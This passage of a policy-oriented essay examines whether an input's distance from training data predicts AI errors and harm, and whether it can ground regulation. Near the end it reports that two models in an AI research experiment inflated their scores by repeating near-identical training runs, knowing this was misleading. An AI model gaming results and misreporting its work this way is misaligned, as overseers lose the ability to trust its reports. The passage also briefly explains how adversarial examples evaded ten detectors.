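test images, where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Testing a million images a second would take some 73,000 years. Even a direct count of failures would need about 4.6 billion independent images without a single one. At a limit of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 23,000 images, so the procedure is much more realistic for systems whose individual failures are less serious.

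The test also does not match the limit. The aviation limit applies to an hour of operation, but gRoMA estimates the probability of failure for an altered image, and a camera takes many images an hour. gRoMA starts only from images that the model already classifies correctly, so a braking system that missed one pedestrian in 20 under perfect conditions could still score well.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The margin is conservative, so a safe system may fail, and an unsafe one always has some chance of passing. Random sampling can miss a small set of inputs that causes catastrophic failures. The authority may choose a range ε that does not reflect the real hazards. Industry has not yet adopted the tools, and the certificate does not cover fairness or explainability.

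The method's most important technical weakness is its assumption that scores are normally distributed. This assumption often fails when researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. In one such test the estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl suggest that developers could narrow or redefine ε until the scores become normal. But the certificate could then cover the variations that suit the method and leave out some that users will encounter.

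The certificate also does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, and it becomes invalid if the conditions of use change materially. Levy and Perl therefore want a monitor that detects when a vehicle leaves the certified range and triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This monitor would need its own evidence of reliability. In the runway tests, a monitor without weather data would have left the system running in fog.

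## Measuring novelty for general-purpose models

The runway detector, the loan model and the toxicity models each do one job with one kind of input. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, accepts almost any text, and its users decide its job. Developers train such a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. These differences make all five choices in a distance-based tier harder.

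### The five choices for a language model

The reference data are the first difficulty. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published all of them:

| Stage of training | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

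Post-training supplies less than 0.04% of the training tokens, but it shapes how the model responds to requests. If a novelty score weights all tokens equally, the post-training data barely affect it. Measuring distance from the post-training data alone would make a question about an obscure river look novel even though pre-training covered it. Outsiders can't calculate either score for most leading models, because the developers keep the data confidential.

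A model can also draw on material outside its training data. Many systems search for documents and add them to the user's request, or let the model use other software. A question about yesterday's election is far from any training data, but the answer may be well supported if the model has received a news report about it.

A text's distance from the training data could be computed from the text itself, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, or the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Each gives a different score. A single threshold is hard to justify because typical distances vary with a text's length and subject. A rule must also define the unit to which its legal consequences apply, and a conversation has no obvious equivalent of one loan application. The unit could be the latest message, the whole conversation or each action that the model takes with other software.

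### New wording, new content and new tasks

A user might ask a model, "What is 48,317 + 90,264?" Probably no training document contains these two numbers together, but the training data contain a great many examples of addition. Another user might type "Cancel my order" to a shop's assistant, which has to cancel it using software the shop installed last week. The phrase is common, but nothing in the training data shows how to operate that software.

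| Request | Wording | Content | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known exam question, paraphrased | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| "What is 48,317 + 90,264?" | New | New | Familiar |
| "Cancel my order", with unfamiliar software | Familiar | Familiar | New |

If the tier is meant to flag requests where the model has had little relevant training, it should flag the third request and not the second.

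In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of a later model, Olmo 3, for "semantic duplicates" of questions from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A semantic duplicate may share no wording with the test question, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Many supposedly unseen questions were therefore new only in their wording.

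The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in this training. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so the comparison is weak. The second half of MuSR was still new in content, but the type of task had become familiar, which a search for duplicates of each question would have missed.

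The main measures differ in what they need, and would probably treat the two short requests as follows:

| Measure | What it needs | The sum | "Cancel my order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text search | Training text | New | Familiar |
| Perplexity | The model's probability for each token | Fairly new, because the digits are unpredictable | Familiar |
| Embedding distance | Training text and a model that represents meaning | Close to other sums | Close to other customer messages |
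| Membership test | Token probabilities and, for the strongest tests, many extra models | Not in the training data | In the training data |

None of these scores would flag "Cancel my order" from the phrase alone. A score that also covered the instructions for the shop's software might, but it would then flag any unfamiliar document a user pasted in, even one that only needed a spelling check.

### Exact search in open training data

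Searching a corpus of trillions of words is now practical for anyone who has a copy. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts phrases in open training corpora and retrieves the documents that contain them. Its index was several times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. Their system counts the occurrences of a phrase of up to ten characters within 0.4 seconds, and of a 1,000-character passage within 25 seconds.

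To measure how familiar a text is, Xu and colleagues compute

η = (number of its 50-character passages found in the corpus) / (number of its 50-character passages)

with a new passage starting at each word. A text counts as "clean" if η is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. By this measure, up to 40% of the entries they tested from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were contaminated, meaning that they also appeared in text collected from the internet.

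The score does not work for either of the short requests because the sum has 24 characters and "Cancel my order" has 15, so neither contains a 50-character passage. With a shorter passage length, the sum would look new because of its digits and "Cancel my order" would look entirely familiar, which is the opposite of what the tier needs.

OLMoTrace highlights long or unusual passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and a step in its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The problem as a whole may be new even if its steps are not, so the result depends on how much text the search compares at once.

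Exact search can miss text after small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows for substituted, inserted and missing words when searching corpora of this size, which should help with light paraphrasing.

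Heavier rewording is a larger problem. Developers use filters to remove test questions from training data, and Spiesberger and colleagues tested these filters on the semantic duplicates they had found. The most effective filter, which looks for matching 50-character passages, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

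perplexity = exp(−[log P(u₁) + log P(u₂ | u₁) + … + log P(u_N | u₁ … u_{N−1})] / N)

Here u₁ to u_N are the text's tokens, and each P is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The main advantage of perplexity is that calculating it doesn't require the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) therefore uses it as a substitute for distance, and reports that OLMo's perplexities correlate strongly with how often short word sequences occur in its training data.

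But perplexity is a likelihood score, and likelihood can rate novel photographs as more familiar than ordinary ones. A similar problem occurs with text. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared several scores on a small language model trained on the Pile, an open collection of text. These are the AUROC percentages for separating text like the Pile from five other kinds:

| Score | 4chan | Reports | Covid | Clinical | Twitter | Average |
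|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.1 | 48.3 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.3 | 54.7 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 97.9 | 67.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.3 | 59.4 | 70.6 | 75.6 | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| AP-OOD | 88.0 | 68.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 99.1 | 86.7 |

Perplexity was almost perfect for tweets and slightly worse than chance for reports. AP-OOD, which learns how much weight to give different parts of a text, had the best average AUROC, but its average FPR95 was 56%. By the usual definition of FPR95, it would mistake more than half of the novel texts for familiar ones. The model in this comparison has only 160 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to the models people use today.

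Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether an idea is new. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found little or no correlation between a perplexity score for AI-generated hypotheses and human judgements of their novelty. The score measured how surprising a hypothesis was relative to the scientific puzzle in the prompt, not to the training data, but the result still shows that improbable wording is different from new content.

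### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a model's answer y as its distance from the closest text d in the training corpus C:

s(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all d in C

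where φ is the embedding and cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, and a regulator could apply it to users' requests as well as to answers.

Davydov and colleagues measured novelty for SmolLM, a family of small models with public pre-training data. The text and search index took up about 20 terabytes. They found that raw similarities are not comparable across lengths and subjects, partly because the search favours short documents. They therefore divide each similarity by the typical similarity for human texts of the same length and kind that were not in the training data. For example, if an answer has a similarity of 0.6 and comparable human texts typically score 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, which means the answer is closer to the training data than those texts usually are. A legal threshold could use this ratio, but someone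 would have to collect unseen human texts for every kind of use.

A nonsensical answer also counts as highly novel, because nothing in the corpus resembles it. In their tests of mathematics and factual questions, Davydov and colleagues dealt with this by including only correct answers. A monitor in a live system could not apply this filter, because the correct answers would not be available to it.

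Training data that is close to a task in an embedding isn't always relevant to it either. Spiesberger and colleagues examined pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and found that between 60% and 85% were duplicates, so they needed a second language model to judge each pair. That model missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate in a hand-checked sample. Training Olmo 3 on the closest texts that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy on MuSR.

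### Testing whether a text was in the training data

When the training data are secret, an auditor can try to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included a particular text. In one of the strongest of these membership tests, the auditor trains many extra models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model's predictions resemble more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran this test with 128 extra models per target in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Under typical training conditions, its AUROC ranged from 55% to 70%, depending on the size of the target. Tests that need less computation often do no better than chance.

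Some earlier studies reported an AUROC of about 80%, but their "unseen" texts were written after the model's training data ended. A test could therefore score well by detecting recent writing, much as the image detectors that Lee and Kang studied learned to recognise particular datasets.

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether one exact text was in the training data, not how far a text is from that data. For most requests that users write themselves, the answer would be no. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls even exact membership a "blurred target", because an unseen text may overlap heavily with training data, and a lightly edited training text no longer matches the original.

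### Audits of whole benchmarks

Auditors can get a stronger signal by pooling results for many texts, for example when checking whether a model has trained on a benchmark. This could help a regulator decide whether a test result counts as evidence about new cases. However, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

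In one part of the study, each audit had 2,000 documents to work with, about as many as a typical benchmark provides. The three methods performed as follows:

| Method | How it works | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect texts with similar texts known to be unseen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates artificial texts for the comparison | 12 of 32 |
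| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model other examples from the dataset makes its predictions worse, a sign of memorisation | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC was right exactly half the time because it flagged every set of documents, including those the model had not trained on. The most accurate method needs a comparison set from the same distribution as the suspect texts. If the two sets differ for a reason other than training, the method can wrongly indicate that the model trained on the suspect texts. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of the training data.

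An audit that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of seen questions that an audit can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable share is about 16%. Detecting a share of 1% would take almost 250,000 questions. For bell-shaped scores, an e of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 64%, within the range that Hayes and colleagues found for their strong test. The formula is only a rough guide, and it was unreliable when Shihab and colleagues tested it on small audits.

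### Tracing an answer to its causes

A regulator might prefer to know which training documents an answer depends on. If an answer about a drug depended on a single forum post, that would be a better reason for caution than any measure of the answer's distance from the training data. Influence functions estimate how strongly each training example affected a particular output, but Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) tested a faster method on a much smaller problem. A language model learned new facts from a known set of abstracts, and the method had to find the abstracts that stated them. The matches in OLMoTrace are not a substitute, since Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

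### What the EU's training summary discloses

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. These are the main items for text:

| Subject | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Amount | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
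| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the others |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether the provider used any, and whether they are text, images or another type |
| Websites the provider crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies |
| User data and AI-generated data | Whether the provider used any, and which services or models they came from |
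| General characteristics | Types of content, languages and the latest collection date |

The provider doesn't have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources. The required sections also leave out documents that a model retrieves while it runs, unless the model learns from them. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but the Commission also expects it to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are.

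This is too little to compute a distance from the full training data. Even the amount of data is vague, since OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens fall into the same band as 4.6 billion would. An auditor could download the public datasets that a summary names and measure distance from those. Including the undisclosed data could only shorten that distance or leave it unchanged. A close match would therefore suggest that a request is familiar, unless the developer had filtered out the matching document. The lack of a match would not show that the request is novel, because the undisclosed data might contain a closer text.

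The summary could support cruder rules that do not need a distance score. A regulator might treat a question as novel if it concerns events after the latest collection date or is in a language the summary does not list.

Few summaries were available at the start of 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five relevant documents in January, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as an official summary. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. More may have appeared since. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were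 on the market before August 2025.

### Declaring a domain for a general-purpose model

If nobody can measure the distance from the training data, a regulator could fall back on a declared operating domain, as in aviation. But a model that accepts any request has no such domain. In *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that this makes evaluating the safety of general models "intractable", because they have too many possible applications and therefore too many risks. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) similarly objects that developers who aim for generality leave the model's purpose under-specified, which makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before release.

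The usual reply is that a company can declare a domain for each application it builds on a model. Khlaaf herself recommends this, and would require a separate risk assessment for every intended use, based on a written domain that covers the application, its users, its interfaces and the groups it could harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise calls for a safety argument about the whole system in its context, whether the AI is narrow or general.

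Khlaaf and those who make this reply therefore agree on much of what an application needs. It is harder to say what remains to be assured about the model itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety in a particular context of use "downstream", and use "upstream" for hazards beyond any one application, such as a model that explains how to make bombs or evades human control. Declaring that a bank's assistant is only for loan questions does not remove the model's ability to answer questions about explosives. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that companies are already putting general-purpose models into safety-critical products such as clinical assistants, and that the way developers build these models can be more complex than context-specific methods were designed to handle.

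A declared domain is easiest to enforce when the application restricts its inputs. If the bank's assistant only reads numbers from a standard payslip, ordinary software can reject anything else. But when customers can type freely, the domain might be "questions about the customer's own loan", and no sensor can measure whether a message falls within it the way one measures an aircraft's roll. The bank would need another model to decide which messages qualify, and that model would be an out-of-distribution detector with the usual weaknesses.

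A declared domain gives a distance-based rule a new set of reference data. The bank could collect 1,000 customer messages for which it has checked the assistant's answers, and use a conformal novelty test to compare each new message with them. The score would then measure distance from tested cases instead of training data, and the bank would not need the model developer's records. The choice of representation would still matter. If the shop in the earlier example had tested "Cancel my order" with its old software, the same phrase would pass after the software changed, unless the representation recorded which software the assistant was using.

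## Whether distance predicts error and harm

A distance-based tier assumes that a model makes more mistakes on inputs far from its reference data, and that those mistakes cause much of the harm regulators want to prevent. Distance does predict mistakes, but only loosely for single-purpose models and even less well for general-purpose ones. How well it predicts harm depends mostly on what people use the system for.

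### New categories that turn out to be familiar

The chemical and mapping studies gave mixed results. Among chemicals that the expert rules had cleared, mutagens were only somewhat more common outside the statistical model's domain than inside it. In the simulated maps of Europe, errors clearly grew with distance. One difficulty is that researchers often decide by intuition which inputs are far from the training data.

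Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested such intuitions on more than 700 prediction tasks. For each task, they removed a group of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry. They had models predict properties of the removed materials, mainly the energy of forming a compound from its elements. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

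Models did well on most of these tests, which were supposed to be hard. When the researchers removed one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%. A rule that flagged every prediction involving a new element would therefore have flagged mostly good predictions.

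To find out why, Li, Rubungo and colleagues compressed the models' representations of the materials to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test material. In the magnesium task, 76% of the test materials were in regions well covered by training data, and predictions for the other 24% were much worse. In the oxygen task, 87% were outside the covered regions, and predictions for them had an R² close to 0, while predictions for the few inside had an R² above 0.9. Another group had presented accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements as evidence that deep learning can extrapolate, but 92% of those materials were in covered regions too.

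These results favour a measured distance over a list of new categories. They give less support to using distance for single decisions, because average error fell as density rose but many individual materials did not follow this pattern. Balestriero and colleagues also used the corners of a cube to show that compression to two dimensions can make isolated points look surrounded.

In one task, adding training data made predictions worse. The researchers increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, none of which contained hydrogen, and ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. The model also consistently overestimated the energy of these compounds. A loan model that behaved like this could underestimate repayment for nearly everyone over 70, which would be worse for them than errors that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

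### Accuracy on the line

Older research suggested that regulators might not need a distance score, because ordinary test results already show which models perform best on new inputs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old test generally remained the best on the new one.

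In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for several other shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar inputs against its accuracy on shifted ones. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. However, each shift had its own line, so a regulator who knew a model's accuracy on familiar inputs could rank it against other models but not predict how many errors it would make in a new setting.

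The pattern also has exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models that did better on familiar inputs did worse on unfamiliar ones. In the materials study, the ranking of models on familiar inputs largely held for new crystal structures but not for new chemistry. Of the five kinds of model tested on the main database, a random forest had the largest errors on familiar inputs, yet it ranked first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest elements.

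*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern to estimate accuracy without knowing the correct answers. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can measure agreement on new inputs immediately and use it to estimate how far accuracy has fallen. Like the chemists' disagreement scores, this method uses models' predictions rather than distance from the training data.

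### Tiny changes that cause errors

Some inputs are extremely close to a familiar example and still cause an error. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

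A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the logit for a class is a weighted sum of n pixel values. Someone who changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the logit will raise it by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|)

while moving the image a straight-line distance of only ε√n. The effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but the distance grows with its square root.

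For an image with 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 1/255 (the smallest step in an ordinary image file) moves the image a distance of about 1.5. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the logit rises by almost 6, about the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example. A second photograph whose pixels typically differ by 0.2 would be about 77 away from the first. Any threshold on pixel distance loose enough to accept ordinary new photographs would therefore also accept the altered one.

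A score based on the network's activations may detect an adversarial change to an input, but an attacker can design the change to evade the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten proposed detectors this way in 2017. Models also make errors close to the training data when there is no attacker. Chemists see such errors at activity cliffs, where very similar molecules differ sharply in potency. A credit model can misjudge a 40-year-old who applies for a loan after interest rates double, because the applicant resembles many past borrowers whose circumstances were quite different.

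### Longer reasoning and new combinations

Researchers rarely plot language models' error against distance, because they cannot agree on how to measure distance. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, argue that robust measurement is intractable for ordinary language tasks, because the training data are uncertain and a problem may break down into steps that the model has seen before. They therefore built a puzzle with only one route to the solution.

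The puzzle hides a formula made of many parts. Each part equals 1 if certain inputs are all 1, and each has an on/off switch. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on parts equal 1. The model receives the parts found so far and new examples, and has to find the next part. Suppose one part is known and equals 1 in an example where the answer is 0. The hidden part must also equal 1, because a single 1 would have made the answer 1.

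With 100 known parts, about half of them switched on, the model has to evaluate about 50 parts before it can learn anything about the hidden part from an example. If it evaluated each part correctly 99% of the time, it would evaluate all 50 correctly in only about 60% of examples.

Koplow and colleagues found that the models' chance of finding the next part collapsed as the number of known parts grew, and that it collapsed sooner for smaller models. This supports the premise if distance means the number of new steps the model has to combine. It doesn't support measuring distance by comparing texts, because the formulas are random and almost certainly absent from the training data whether short or long. The collapse disappeared when the models could write and run code, although the puzzles were just as new.

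Experiments with models trained on artificial tasks show a similar effect from written reasoning. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models learned to apply short sequences of simple operations, such as reversing or rotating. Models that wrote out the steps stayed accurate on sequences of nine steps, even when these included an operation they had seen only on its own. Models that answered without writing out the steps did badly. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) likewise reports that models that answer directly do worse on problems longer than those in training, while models that write out their reasoning do not.

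A model's later training also affects how well it handles unfamiliar input. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on combinations of skills and then varied the kind of input. The model did better than its starting version on every kind, although the advantage was smaller for some unfamiliar graphs. Two models can therefore have different chances of success on the same unfamiliar input, even if it is equally far from their original training text.

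*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* provides evidence closer to everyday language, using perplexity as a substitute for distance. Language models' internal activations can often separate true statements from false ones, but this separation weakened as the wording became less like the training data, even when the facts themselves were familiar.

### Inventing a method the model had not seen

A harder test is to ask a model for an idea that its training data do not contain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. It used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models whose training data did not include the technique to invent something that improved on an existing method as much as the technique did.

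OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better, as the premise predicts. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, but did not match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. The newer models were also more capable in general, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of familiarity. The experiment also covered only one technique.

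Sol and Fable 5 also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a good score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. A company that relied on a model's own account of its work on an unfamiliar task could therefore miss a failure.

Two other results from 2026 are consistent with this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents fell short, and notes that their successes have been on tasks with easily verified results. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little sign that models improved when they played the same complex game repeatedly.

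### Puzzle games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 seems designed to produce the kind of failure expected under a distance-based tier. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score reflects both success and how many actions the player takes compared with people.

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, recalls that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. The scores in May were no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They then rose quickly. The September figures below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

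| Reported | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The developer's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect from such settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores also vary with the amount of reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The model's training data and the games were the same each time, so a distance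 score would have been identical.

These results do not prove that models can handle anything new. Developers may have trained later models on the public example games or similar ones, which would have made the test games more familiar. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. But a regulator who had concluded from the May scores that models fail in unfamiliar environments would have had to revise that view by September.

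Some of the progress comes from learning during the game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents try a few moves, record in files the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out, and consult those files later. After an hour of play, the game is no longer new to the system, even though it is as far from the training data as before.

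### Proofs of open problems

The clearest evidence that models can succeed beyond their training data comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data could not have contained a proof.

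A distance score would probably not have flagged the request. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a question about it is very close to the training data, and only the answer was new. The same is true of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. If regulators measured the novelty of answers instead, a correct proof and a made-up one might look equally new.

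The proofs also do not show how often models make errors. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. A computer can also reject a faulty proof, so a mathematician can let a model fail many times and keep the one attempt that works. A patient who asks about an unusual combination of symptoms gets one answer and has no program to check it. A reliable check can therefore matter more than how familiar the question is.

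Models with these abilities still fail at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Office tasks and everyday requests are common, and a score that compares texts would place many of them near the training data.

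### A rare error can cost more than a common one

Even a perfect forecast of errors would not be a forecast of harm. The expected cost of a decision is

probability of an error × average cost of an error

Suppose a mortgage system assesses applicants similar to those in its training data. It errs in 2% of decisions and each error costs €50,000, so its expected cost is €1,000 per decision. A second system sorts photographs from a newly discovered cave, which are unlike anything in its training data. It errs on 20% of them, but each error costs only €10, so its expected cost is €2 per photograph.

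A tier based on distance alone would put the cave system under the stricter rules, although the mortgage system's errors have an expected cost per decision 500 times as high. Measuring distance better would not solve this, because the cave system's expected cost would be only €10 per decision even if it were wrong every time. Distance can change which of two systems has the higher expected cost only if their errors do similar amounts of harm, and the harm from AI errors ranges from a misfiled picture to a death.

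### Harms that need no unfamiliar input

The formula also leaves out harm that occurs when a model works as its developer intended. A model trained on biased decisions can reproduce them most faithfully for the people who appear most often in its data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program ranked patients by predicted medical costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

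Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, and its patients were not unusual. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of illness, and comparing new patients with old ones cannot reveal that mistake.

Dangerous knowledge is an even clearer case, because harm can increase with accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards for those abilities. A model is more useful to someone planning an attack if its training covered the subject thoroughly. If distance affects this risk at all, requests near the training data may be more dangerous, because the answers are more likely to work.

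A distance score is also of little help to regulators dealing with fraud and surveillance. Writing a persuasive letter or recognising a face is a familiar task for many models, and the harm comes from the purpose. Regulators have to address these risks through rules on use, access and safeguards.

### What distance adds when the use is known

Within a single use, errors often have similar costs, so distance can help to show which decisions need more attention. Suppose 5% of the mortgage system's applicants are unfamiliar and the model errs more often on them:

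| Applicants | Share of decisions | Error rate | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 1.5% | €750 |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 11.5% | €5,750 |
| All | 100% | 2% | €1,000 |

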